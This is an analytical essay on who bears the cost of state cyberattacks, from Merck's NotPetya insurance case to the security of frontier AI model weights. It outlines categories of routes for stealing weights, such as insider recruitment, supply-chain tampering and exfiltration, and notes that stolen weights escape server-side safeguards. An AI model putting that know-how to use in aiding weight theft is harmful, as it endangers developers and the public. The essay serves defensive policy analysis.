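Sony paid for its own repairs, as most companies do after a state attack. A company can try to recover the money by suing the foreign government or claiming on its insurance. Sovereign immunity usually blocks the lawsuit, and insurers have long refused to cover war. If both fail, the company's owners bear the loss, along with customers and suppliers who had no say in its security.

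### Suing the foreign state

The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 bars lawsuits against foreign governments in American courts unless one of its exceptions applies. One exception, quoted in Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day*, covers injury or property damage "occurring in the United States" and caused by a foreign state's wrongful act. Courts have read this exception narrowly, though its wording seems to cover damage to a hacked company.

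In the leading case, *Doe v. Republic of Ethiopia* (2017), an Ethiopian dissident living in Maryland, who used the name Kidane, accused Ethiopia of tricking him into installing software that spied on him. The D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal of his case because the exception applies only if the entire wrong took place in the United States. According to Lawfare, the judges found that Ethiopia had plotted, programmed and sent the alleged hack from abroad. Almost every foreign attack on an American company fits that description. In 2019 a federal judge in New York dismissed the Democratic National Committee's claims against Russia over the committee's stolen emails for much the same reason.

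The entire-wrong requirement gives a government more protection when it hacks a company from home than when it sends an agent to break into the company's offices. *The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act in the Age of Transnational Surveillance* (2023) found that nobody had yet won an electronic privacy suit against a foreign state, and urged courts to drop the requirement.

In *Hacks Dangerous to Human Life*, Martin (2021) looks for a way around foreign states' immunity in a 2016 law that made it easier to sue them over terrorism in the United States. This might work for an attack that shut down a hospital, but not for the copying of an aircraft design, which doesn't endanger anyone's life. A company that won would still have to collect the money, and American law protects most of a foreign state's property from seizure. Allowing these suits also carries a diplomatic risk, because foreign courts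 could respond by hearing claims about the NSA's hacking.

### Merck's 40,000 computers

The drug maker Merck had a better chance against its insurers. Its office in Ukraine used M.E.Doc, a program for sending tax data to the Ukrainian government. Hackers had broken into the system that distributed the program's updates, and NotPetya reached Merck through it on June 27, 2017. The malware infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds, and more than 40,000 in the end. Merck put its losses at over $1.4 billion, according to the ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*.

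Merck had 26 "all risks" property policies, which cover every cause of loss they don't specifically exclude. They covered corrupted data and software, and would pay up to $1.75 billion after Merck bore the first $150 million. But they excluded "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. Merck sued in early August 2018. Later that month most of the insurers formally refused to pay, citing a consultant's finding that Russia was very likely behind the attack. Many insurers settled during the lawsuit, leaving eight still disputing almost $700 million.

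Insurers exclude war because they can't estimate its cost and because it can hit many customers at once. Fire insurance works because few factories burn at the same time, so many premiums pay for a few losses. NotPetya was more like a war than a fire, since it spread to at least 64 countries.

The insurers argued that "hostile" means showing ill will, so the exclusion covers any harm a government inflicts on purpose. The trial judge disagreed in December 2021, noting that insurers had known for years that states carried out cyberattacks but had kept the old wording. The New Jersey Superior Court's Appellate Division upheld the decision in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). Because courts interpret exclusions narrowly, it held that this one "requires the involvement of military action".

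Earlier cases supported that reading. Insurers had to pay for a Pan Am airliner that hijackers blew up, but not for a milk plant near Saigon that burned down after an aircraft dropped a flare during military operations. NotPetya had struck a civilian software company and its civilian customers, so the judges didn't have to decide whether Russia was responsible. They also declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover.

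New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but the remaining insurers settled shortly before the argument in January 2024, as Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) reported. The terms are confidential (Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024)). The appeal ruling is still good law in New Jersey, though courts elsewhere needn't follow it. The obvious remedy for insurers after the ruling was to write a clearer exclusion, and many had already done so.

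### Lloyd's writes a new exclusion

Lloyd's of London is a marketplace where groups of investors, called syndicates, sell insurance. In August 2022 it required their standalone cyber policies to exclude serious state-backed attacks starting March 31, 2023. Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023) noted that other insurers' policies might differ, although Munich Re, one of the largest cyber insurers, supported the change.

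The required exclusion is narrower than many headlines suggested. Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2025), a model clause, excludes state cyberattacks that are part of a war. Outside war, it excludes those with a "major detrimental impact" on a country's security or on its functioning through the loss of essential services. An attack like the one on Sony would normally be covered. But *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024) lists several kinds of clause that Lloyd's accepts, and the strictest excludes every state-backed attack, so two customers of the same market may have very different protection.

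It is unclear whether the model clause would have covered Merck. NotPetya disrupted banks and government offices in Ukraine, which could make Ukraine an "impacted state". The clause makes an exception for computers outside the impacted state, so Merck's machines in New Jersey might have been covered. However, the exception doesn't apply to attacks that are part of a war, and Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014. The insurers could have argued that NotPetya was part of that conflict. The new wording settles the argument about the word "hostile", but companies and insurers could still dispute whether a state was "impacted" or whether an attack was part of a war.

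The insurer also has to prove that a state was responsible. The original 2021 model clauses relied mainly on whether the affected country's government had blamed another state, according to Allens' *Insurance in a time of cyber war* (2022). These attribution provisions were the most controversial (Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint*, 2023). Under the revised clause, both sides must instead consider whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" is available. An official accusation counts as evidence but isn't required.

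That evidence may be slow to arrive. The White House took almost eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya, while a company with no working computers needs money within days. And the best proof may be an intercepted message that no intelligence agency will show to a court. Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* suggests that insurers may pay for the emergency response while reserving the right to refuse the rest of the claim. The company then gets expert help quickly, but still doesn't know who will pay for months of lost production.

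Sony benefited when the FBI named North Korea as its attacker. A company whose insurance excludes state attacks could lose its cover after a similar announcement, so it has a financial reason to hope the attacker remains unknown, and perhaps to help investigators less.

### War damage, terrorism and the cyber backstop

The American government has sold war insurance before. Right after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, it covered property against war damage free of charge, according to Time's *Insurance*. From July 1942, property owners had to pay the War Damage Corporation, a public body, for this cover. The corporation set premiums with the commerce secretary's approval, as the federal court in *Matson Nav. Co. v. War Damage Corp* (1947) explained. The policies paid for damage from "enemy attack", including damage that American forces caused while fighting one off. Congress limited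 the public money behind the scheme to $1 billion.

Private insurers issued the policies and, according to PropertyCasualty360's *FDR Covered War Risks, So Why Can't Pres. Bush?* (2006), bore 10 percent of losses above the premiums collected, up to $20 million in all. Within a month the corporation had collected nearly $119 million to cover $94 billion of property, or about $1.27 per $1,000. By the end of the war it covered $122 billion and had paid only $470,000 in claims.

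The scheme did well because the enemy hardly bombed American property, so its results don't show that the premiums were adequate. The $1 billion was less than 1 percent of the value of the property insured. Cyberattacks also differ from wartime bombing because it's harder to tell whether an enemy is responsible, and companies can do more to prevent them than homeowners could do to prevent bombing in 1942.

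Congress tried a different design after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars and led them to exclude terrorism from their policies. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer terrorism cover with most kinds of commercial property and liability insurance, and commits the government to sharing large losses with them. A public promise to cover losses above what private insurers will cover is called a government backstop. Customers who accept the offer pay their insurers for it, but the insurers pay the government nothing in advance.

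The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) sets out the present terms for sharing losses between insurers and the government. The government pays only if the treasury secretary certifies an act of terrorism and insured losses from certified acts exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its relevant premiums from the year before, and the government then pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above that. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in claims would pay $300 million, and the government would pay $400 million. Neither insurers nor the government owe anything for losses beyond a combined $100 billion a year. The Treasury can recover its spending through a surcharge on commercial policyholders, and in some cases must recover 140 percent of it.

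The programme can cover a cyberattack, but many state attacks wouldn't qualify. The attacker must be trying to coerce American civilians or influence the American government, and the damage must normally be in the United States. A spy who secretly copies designs isn't coercing anyone, and NotPetya was aimed at Ukraine. The programme also reimburses only losses that a policy covers, so it doesn't help a company whose insurer has validly excluded the loss.

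Several groups therefore want a separate backstop for catastrophic cyberattacks. Leader's Edge's *Backstopping Losses* cites estimates collected by GAO, Congress's auditor, that one severe incident could cost from $2.8 billion to $1 trillion. That range shows why private insurers are nervous, but it is so wide that it is almost useless for setting a premium. In November 2023 a Treasury official described a "tentative conclusion" that any federal scheme would concentrate on catastrophic risk, according to Claims Journal's *Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Warranted With Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2023).

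Business Executives for National Security's *Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop* (2024) proposed a public pool to cover losses that war exclusions leave uninsured, with private insurers still assessing customers and paying claims. Victims could be paid before the attacker is identified, because either the insurer or the pool would owe the money. The pool would also give insurers a reason to call any expensive attack an act of war, so an independent party would have to check how they classify attacks.

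By mid-2026 the idea had made little progress. In March the Treasury requested comments on whether to change the deductible or the federal share for cyber losses (*2026 Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*, 2026). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) replied that terrorism insurance was the wrong tool and that Congress should create a standalone programme. State insurance regulators saw no shortage of cover like the one after 2001. The Treasury's June report recorded both views. A joint assessment that GAO had recommended in 2022 was still unfinished in April.

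The terrorism programme expires at the end of 2027. A House bill would extend it for seven years with largely the same structure, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*. Congress has not settled who would pay the premiums for a cyber backstop, what would trigger payment or how high the cap would be. A trigger based on the size of the loss would work better than one based on the attacker's identity, because accountants can estimate the loss long before officials agree on who caused it.

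### The Jaguar Land Rover loan

Without a scheme agreed in advance, a government has to improvise. In late August 2025, a cyberattack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), Britain's largest carmaker. Criminal hackers calling themselves Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed responsibility, and the British government didn't accuse a foreign state. Forrester's *Too Big To Fail, Cyber Edition* (2025) says the shutdown lasted more than four weeks and threatened suppliers that depended on JLR's orders.

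On September 28 the government guaranteed a commercial bank's £1.5 billion loan to the company. Computing's *Government issues £1.5bn loan guarantee to JLR after cyberattack halts production* called the guarantee the first known case of the British government giving a company financial help because of a cyberattack. In October the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit organisation that grades the severity of cyberattacks, estimated the cost to the British economy at £1.9 billion and the number of organisations affected at more than 5,000.

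JLR has to repay the guaranteed loan over five years, and taxpayers lose money only if it can't, so the guarantee didn't compensate JLR for that £1.9 billion. According to OODA Loop's *Cyberattack on JLR Prompts £1.5 Billion UK Government Intervention*, JLR had reportedly failed to arrange cyber insurance before the attack, and there were fears that the rescue would encourage criminals to target British companies with weak security. In RUSI's *‘Moral hazard’ warning after £1.5bn government loan guarantee for JLR* (2025), Jamie MacColl, a cybersecurity researcher at the defence think tank, called it "the real moral hazard issue" that other companies might now decide not to buy insurance or invest in security.

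The guarantee creates some moral hazard, meaning that companies may take less care because someone else will bear the loss, but the danger is easy to exaggerate. JLR lost weeks of production and still owes the money, so few executives are likely to neglect security because of the guarantee. It is more likely to affect whether companies buy insurance, because a very large employer, unlike a small supplier, may now expect the government to lend when no bank will. The government could have reduced the problem by lending directly to suppliers, who had no control over JLR's security, and leaving JLR to borrow on its own credit. That would have been slower, because the government would have had to assess thousands of firms.

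### A backstop that leaves a reason to take care

A backstop can limit moral hazard by leaving part of the loss with the company. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack would cost a company $1 billion and has a 10 percent chance of happening each year. A security measure costing $12 million a year would halve that chance. On average, the measure would save the company five percent of its share of the loss each year, which exceeds the cost of the measure only if that share is more than $240 million.

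| Terms of the backstop | Company pays after an attack | Yearly gain from the measure | Worth $12 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backstop | $1 billion | $50 million | Yes |
| Government pays everything | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| $200 million deductible | $200 million | $10 million | No |
| Company pays 20% of the loss | $200 million | $10 million | No |
| Deductible, then 20% of the rest | $360 million | $18 million | Yes |

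A free and complete backstop removes the company's financial reason to buy the measure. The deductible and the shared loss each restore some of that reason, but in this example the company needs both before it will buy. In the last row, it pays the first $200 million and then a fifth of the remaining $800 million.

A deductible gives a company a reason to prevent attacks, and sharing the remaining loss also gives it a reason to limit the damage from those that succeed. Suppose better backups, at $3 million a year, would cut the damage from an attack to $600 million. With only a deductible, the company pays $200 million either way, so it gains nothing from the backups. If it also pays a fifth of the rest, the backups save it $80 million per attack. That saving is worth $4 million a year even after the security measure has halved the risk, so the company buys the backups too.

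A premium can also give a company some incentive to improve its security if the price falls when it does. The surcharge in the terrorism programme can't, because careful and careless policyholders both pay it. The insurer bears that programme's deductible, and has to pass the incentive on to companies through its own terms, such as the $150 million that Merck had to bear. Even with a well-designed backstop, a company considers only its own loss, not the rest of the country's.

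### Secrets that stay copied

Merck could replace its computers and estimate what the interruption had cost, but a company can't make a design secret again after a foreign government has copied it. The company still has the original, so it may have no loss to show an insurer at first. It may lose sales to a foreign rival years later, when it's hard to tell whether the theft or ordinary competition is the cause. Many cyber policies therefore don't cover the value of a company's own stolen trade secrets.

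A public payment could keep the owner in business, but the foreign government would still have the design or, in an AI developer's case, the model weights. Money also cannot restore the privacy of the conversations that the Salt Typhoon hackers heard. A backstop is therefore most useful for attacks that stop a business from working. Where the danger is theft of a secret, public money does more good if it is spent before the attack, on something like Measure B.

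## What AI developers can and cannot do against state attackers

Spending public money to prevent a theft makes sense only if the protection works, and it is unclear how much protection money can currently buy for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. A foreign state targeting OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind would most want a model's weights. These are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

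### What a thief gets

A thief who copies an AI model's weights has a finished product, whereas a state that steals an aircraft design still needs factories, engineers and years of testing before anything flies. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), cited reports that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that period cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Using a stolen model takes far fewer resources than training one, but the thief would still need enough specialised chips and knowledge of the model's structure, which RAND thought the weights might reveal.

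The thief may also escape some of the model's safeguards, because they run on the developer's own servers. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a close reading of that document on the security blog ai.rud.is. Fable 5 has more filters to block dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 is available only to invited organisations. Anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would therefore have Mythos 5 as well. The copy would keep any tendency to refuse requests that Anthropic had trained into the weights, but further training can weaken it.

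Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights either. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a digital key that gave them access to its Mythos Preview model for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it because the model was running on machines it could control. It could not do the same if the weights had been copied to a data centre in Beijing or Moscow. Colonial could restart its pipeline, but a developer whose weights are stolen can at most hope that newer models will make the stolen one obsolete.

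RAND knew of at least one leading AI model, and possibly a second, that had permanently leaked. The developers were Meta and the French company Mistral. No foreign state was behind either leak, so these cases are better evidence that leaks can't be reversed than that states are stealing models.

### Five levels and 38 routes

A RAND team led by Sella Nevo interviewed 32 experts, including 14 employees of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It then defined five security levels, each meant to stop stronger attackers than the level before it.

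| Level | Attacker the protection should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

Like the design basis threat for nuclear plants, the scale is based on what attackers can do, not on who sent them. The same government could fall in either of the last two rows, depending on how much it wanted a particular model, and the developer would have to guess which row applied.

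The experts also helped to estimate which attackers could use which routes to the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-authored RAND's study, gives the total as 38 distinct routes. RAND generally kept a route if it found evidence of its use in a real attack or if several experts vouched for it. The feasibility scores are rougher, because they are rounded averages of opinion and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes.

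Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, sorts the 38 routes into nine groups. Four are familiar from attacks on other companies:

- running unauthorised code, often through a software flaw
- stealing or guessing someone's login
- defeating the system that checks logins
- getting around the main defences, for example through a forgotten extra copy of the data

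The five groups are eavesdropping and similar ways into isolated networks; physical entry; tampering by or through suppliers; recruiting, bribing or blackmailing staff; and weaknesses specific to AI software.

Equifax's missing fix and Colonial's old account belong to the first two groups, and a developer can deal with problems like those by itself. The physical group includes a military takeover of the building, which no company could resist. Most of the difficult problems fall between these extremes. Defense against a state is a weakest-link problem in Varian's sense, because a state that can place an agent on the staff doesn't need to defeat the firewall.

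RAND doubted that a company could reach the top security level, SL5, alone. Announcing a new version of its safety policy in February, Anthropic (2026) cited RAND's judgment that this level was "currently not possible" and would need help from the national security community. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also relies on a state's intelligence and security agencies for SL5 and the upper end of SL4. Companies therefore lack some of the necessary technology, which doesn't exist yet, and some of the necessary powers, which belong to governments.

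### What a level 5 developer would have to build

The SL5 Task Force has made the most detailed attempt to describe the top level. It is a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that includes security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

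The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach this level within six months of deciding to. It isn't asking them to operate at this level now. The draft therefore concentrates on preparations that take years and leaves most ordinary security controls to later versions.

Its central requirement is a network with no connection to the outside world. Within this network, the computers that work directly with the weights are kept in "weight enclaves", which are even more isolated and each occupy a single building. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run there. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave each second, so getting the weights out would take too long even for a thief who had defeated every other defence.

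The limit works because weights are very large. Companies keep the sizes of their models secret, but an illustrative model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy out the whole model in 27 minutes. At one megabit a second, it would take about six months, or less if the thief compressed the weights. That speed can still carry roughly 20,000 words of plain text a second, which is plenty for a team of researchers reading the model's answers.

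Limiting how fast data can leave a site isn't enough to protect the weights of a popular model. If a million customers each received ten words a second, the model's answers would need 480 megabits a second, and an attacker could steal the weights at that rate in about nine hours. Spreading the customers over many separate sites would help, but the company would then have to guard a copy of the weights at each one.

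The standard avoids this problem by allowing nothing on the protected network to be publicly accessible. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves, so that using a model internally is worth more than selling access to it. Some companies may soon fit that description, but most frontier developers earn money by letting customers use their best models over the internet. If a company also runs the same weights on ordinary servers for those customers, the enclave protects only the copy inside it.

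The buildings would resemble the rooms in which American officials read top-secret documents. They would have continuous, windowless walls, shielding to contain stray electromagnetic signals, double doors to control access, and no wireless devices. At least two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Anyone without the highest of five internal clearance levels would need a constant escort.

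Secure chips are harder to obtain. A chip must decrypt the weights to calculate with them, so Thiergart and colleagues want chips that hide the decrypted weights from the rest of the computer, encrypt what they send each other and resist physical tampering. Current products don't fully meet these requirements. The memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depends partly on a separate processor, and Nvidia's security claims don't cover physical attacks. Chipmakers have to include these features in the design before manufacture begins, so developers need to request them years before buying the chips.

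### What it would do to research

Several of the standard's measures would slow research, some of them severely. Researchers couldn't write and test code interactively inside an enclave. Data from outside, including training data, would stay in a separate holding area while software scanned it for hidden attacks and people reviewed anything flagged. Someone would have to carry large data transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. Companies increasingly want to train one model across several sites, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might become infeasible under the standard.

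To limit the burden, the proposal would place fewer restrictions on the rest of the protected network. AI models could write and run experiments there in confined environments without the full human review required for enclave code. This is a sensible compromise for protecting weights, but it gives less protection to the ideas behind them.

The techniques and know-how that make models better are valuable too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) identifies 44 routes to them. This knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and a short conversation or a glance at a screen may be enough to steal it. According to attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. A limit on outgoing data strict enough to delay the theft of a model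 for months would still let a few pages of notes out immediately.

### Who can supply each kind of protection

| Supplier | Examples | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Two-person approval for access to weights, limits on outgoing data, secure rooms, background interviews | Cost, inconvenience and slower research |
| Common research | Chips that keep weights hidden, detection of hidden attacks in training data, shared designs for safe access to models | The technology is immature and every developer benefits from it |
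| A government | Checks against intelligence records, knowledge of foreign operations, tests using a state's own methods | Law, secrecy and other demands on the agencies |

AI developers can take several precautions against state attackers without help from an intelligence agency. They can find and delete stray copies of their model weights, keep weights off researchers' own laptops, require a second person's approval before anyone moves them, and reduce the number of people with direct access. These measures also protect against criminals and dishonest employees, so companies have their own reasons to pay for them. In *Security*, an undated talk, Thiergart said that weights were still sometimes stored on researchers' own laptops, though companies were moving away from this.

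Research is a best-shot problem, because one good design can serve everyone. No developer gains enough from a new chip feature to pay for all the work, and a chipmaker may not add it for a single customer. Some of the research may fail. Thiergart and colleagues say that nobody can yet reliably detect malicious content that a skilled attacker has hidden in training data. Their standard requires companies to screen the data anyway and to invest in better detection, but a company could do both and still not be secure.

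Vetting is the clearest example of the limits on private companies' powers. Under the standard, applicants fill in a form modelled on the one for American security clearances, but the employer may check it only against sources that a private company can lawfully use. The employer can find a criminal conviction but can't ask an intelligence agency whether the applicant has been meeting a foreign case officer. Laws in states such as California and Illinois also restrict how employers investigate and monitor staff. Thiergart and colleagues list whether private vetting is adequate as their first open question, and suggest that companies may need government contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legislation.

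Government vetting would create a different problem, because many of the best researchers at American AI companies aren't American citizens. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, rules out requiring a clearance for everyone, since it could drive away the people who give those companies their lead. Under the standard, researchers could reach the protected network only from the secure rooms, where anyone below the top clearance level needs an escort. A company would have to get most of its researchers cleared at that level, hire many escorts, or keep much of its research off the network.

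Governments also know things that no company can lawfully find out, such as which developer a foreign service has decided to target and what methods it has used elsewhere. A developer without that knowledge might spend heavily on its firewalls while the attacker recruits one of its cleaners. The government and its contractors can also use network encryption devices certified to a higher standard than those ordinary companies can buy.

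Testing may be the most neglected item on this list. A developer that has never faced a state's best hackers can't be confident that it would stop them, and commercial testers lack a state's tools. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which government teams use undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and real employees' logins to attack important AI systems. The draft standard, by contrast, would have the company's own security chief approve its secure rooms. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this would give meaningful assurance. That is a fair question because, as with mock attacks on nuclear plants, it matters who does the checking.

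### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's published commitments show how a company can promise strong security and still leave out the attackers who are hardest to stop. In May 2025 it introduced a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) along with its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists protecting the model's weights from theft as one of the aims. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own category and is not the same as RAND's SL3.

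According to passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, as well as state programmes that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". It excludes states that develop a new method of attack for a chosen target, which a state that wants a frontier model has strong reason to do. Anthropic also said it expected to need a higher standard against state theft later, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically.

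Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It gave RAND's doubts that a company could protect itself unaided as one reason for the change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, keeps this separation. The separation is more honest than a promise Anthropic couldn't keep, but it also moves the strongest protection towards the measures that no company has to take until others agree.

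Nevo's 2025 essay criticised the other two companies. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause a mass-casualty event. SL2 isn't meant to stop a cybercrime syndicate, let alone a state. Nevo found no commitment by OpenAI to any concrete security measure or benchmark for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These criticisms cover only those dangers and the companies' frameworks of early 2025. They are evidence of what the companies were willing to promise in public, which may be less than what they did.

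### The reviews of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 (SL-3) on RAND's scale, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

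Anthropic objected that RAND did the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a serious limitation, since a company keeps many of its best defences secret. But outsiders can miss weaknesses as easily as strengths, so the rating is less certain but not necessarily too low. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

Anthropic's own earlier admissions are better evidence. Its August risk report excludes sophisticated insiders, and state attackers with chains of previously unknown flaws, from the scope of its current protections. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, including itself, could yet stop such attackers. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness in public, although saying that every competitor shares it softens the admission. The exclusion of sophisticated insiders also fits a rating just below level 3, the level at which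 RAND expects protection against insiders.

The risk report lists ten measures Anthropic uses to protect weights. They include limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access, physical login keys, a list of permitted programs, and hourly identity checks for staff with special privileges. Several resemble milder versions of the SL5 standard's requirements. Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten from the public version, and ai.rud.is notes that readers can't tell which six. The secrecy is reasonable because a list of exceptions would help an attacker, but it prevents the public from judging how well the measures work.

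Anthropic expects protecting model weights to become harder for three reasons. It keeps adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies, and each new site gives attackers another target. AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than companies can improve their defences. And as developers make it harder to exploit their models through ordinary customer accounts, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. A developer that succeeds in stopping misuse and distillation (training a rival model on its model's outputs) may therefore have to spend more on guarding the weights.

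An NSA warning two days before the Financial Times article added to the concern about the reviews. The agency said that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies threatened widely used encryption. A foreign intelligence service that broke into one of those companies might now be looking for a mathematical method as well as a model, and the method could be small enough to get past any limit on outgoing data.

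### Nevo's pessimism about markets and Brundage's about fatalism

Nevo accepts that AI companies want to protect their property, but gives two reasons why competition won't lead them to adopt the top level of security. The first is the same externality that kept the hypothetical manufacturer from buying Measure B. If a foreign state secretly plants a weakness in a model to exploit in a future war, the developer's peacetime profits don't suffer. The second is that developers are racing each other, and a company that invests heavily in security falls behind those that don't.

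The second reason depends on how much the measures slow a company down. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its closest rival. If new security rules halve its speed, the rival catches up in six months, but if they slow it by 5 percent, catching up takes five years. Rosen said the companies need improvements including isolated networks, stricter control of suppliers and limits on employees' access. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reported that these could slow the development of models. Nobody has published a good measurement of how much, which makes Nevo's argument about racing hard to judge but doesn't affect the argument about externalities.

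Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argued in early 2025 against what he called "security doomers", people who think that developers can't protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He concedes that companies acting alone will not do enough to stop such attackers, and that algorithmic secrets are mostly too easy to carry away in someone's head.

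Brundage thinks there is hope if companies focus on a narrower target, the model's weights. The weights are large, and almost nobody needs to handle them directly, since customers and most researchers only need to send the model questions and receive answers. A company could therefore keep the weights in something like a vault and let only approved kinds of traffic in and out. Brundage wants stealing a model to cost much more than training an equivalent one, though he doesn't expect perfect protection.

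That test requires too little security against some attackers. The developer has to make theft cost more than the model is worth to the thief. A state that can't get enough advanced chips may be unable to train an equivalent model at any price, and would then pay far more for a stolen one than the original cost to train. Export controls on chips, which Brundage supports, could have this effect.

Some of Brundage's comparisons support his argument better than others. Governments have kept nuclear weapons away from terrorists, but warheads stay in storage while AI models are in constant use. The secret cryptographic keys that protect online commerce are a closer match, because billions of people depend on them every day and very few have access to them. But a company can keep such a key inside a handful of small devices, while a large AI service needs its weights on thousands of chips at once.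 The comparison supports restricting access to weights more than it supports the belief that a company can keep them in one safe place.

He also thinks that shared research would lower the cost. His two priorities are chips that can protect weights of realistic size while the weights are in use, and free, well-documented software that gives employees access to a model but not to its weights. Both are in the second row of the table and would help a small developer as well as OpenAI.

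Neither Nevo nor Brundage expects private incentives to be enough, and both want the government to fund research that companies can use when they need it. They differ mainly over how much to protect. Brundage wants to secure the weights of the few models that matter most, at the lowest possible cost, and to accept that other secrets will leak. Nevo also wants to prevent sabotage, and thinks that full protection would eventually take government-owned data centres costing tens of billions of dollars.

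Brundage is right that the difficulty of stopping every attack is a poor reason to leave weights on laptops or skip a second person's approval. Companies this rich can also reach level 3, so the power of foreign states would be a weak excuse for failing to meet it fully. Nevo's argument is stronger at level 5, because companies cannot buy intelligence records or a chip that nobody has designed, however much they spend. Nevo proposes a feasibility study, followed by small government-backed pilot facilities that would run models without training them. The pilots could test both views before anyone pays for a full-scale data centre, because engineers would learn how much protection is possible while people are still using the model.

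## Drawing the line for AI developers

Pilot facilities could show how much protection is possible, but not who should pay for it. Responsibility could be divided between an AI developer and its government in four ways. Under private responsibility, the developer has full responsibility for its own protection. Under a mandatory standard, the government sets the required level of protection and the developer pays for it. Under shared protection, the developer pays for protection up to a set level, and the government supplies or funds anything above it. Under the fourth arrangement, the government runs the protected sites itself.

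### Who wants what

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, says the main supporters of private responsibility are AI companies and their lobbyists, policymakers who care most about innovation, and some conservatives. According to Arnold, a political scientist who disagrees with them, they argue that companies already have strong reasons to keep their models out of Chinese hands, so Washington should restrict chip exports, avoid burdensome rules and let American developers stay ahead by moving faster.

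That argument covers protections like Measure A but not those like Measure B, which mostly benefits other people. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a slightly stricter version that would require developers to publish their safety tests and their plans for reducing risk. Arnold is right that publication won't keep out a foreign intelligence service, though it may embarrass a careless developer.

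Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the Financial Times that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more," according to Mehta. Faisal adds that she sees a mismatch between what the companies say about the risks of AI and what they spend on security. Her quoted remarks don't settle who should pay, but her complaint about spending suggests that the companies should. The complaint is fair, because a company that warns the public its product could help cause a catastrophe is in a weak position to argue that protecting the product costs too much.

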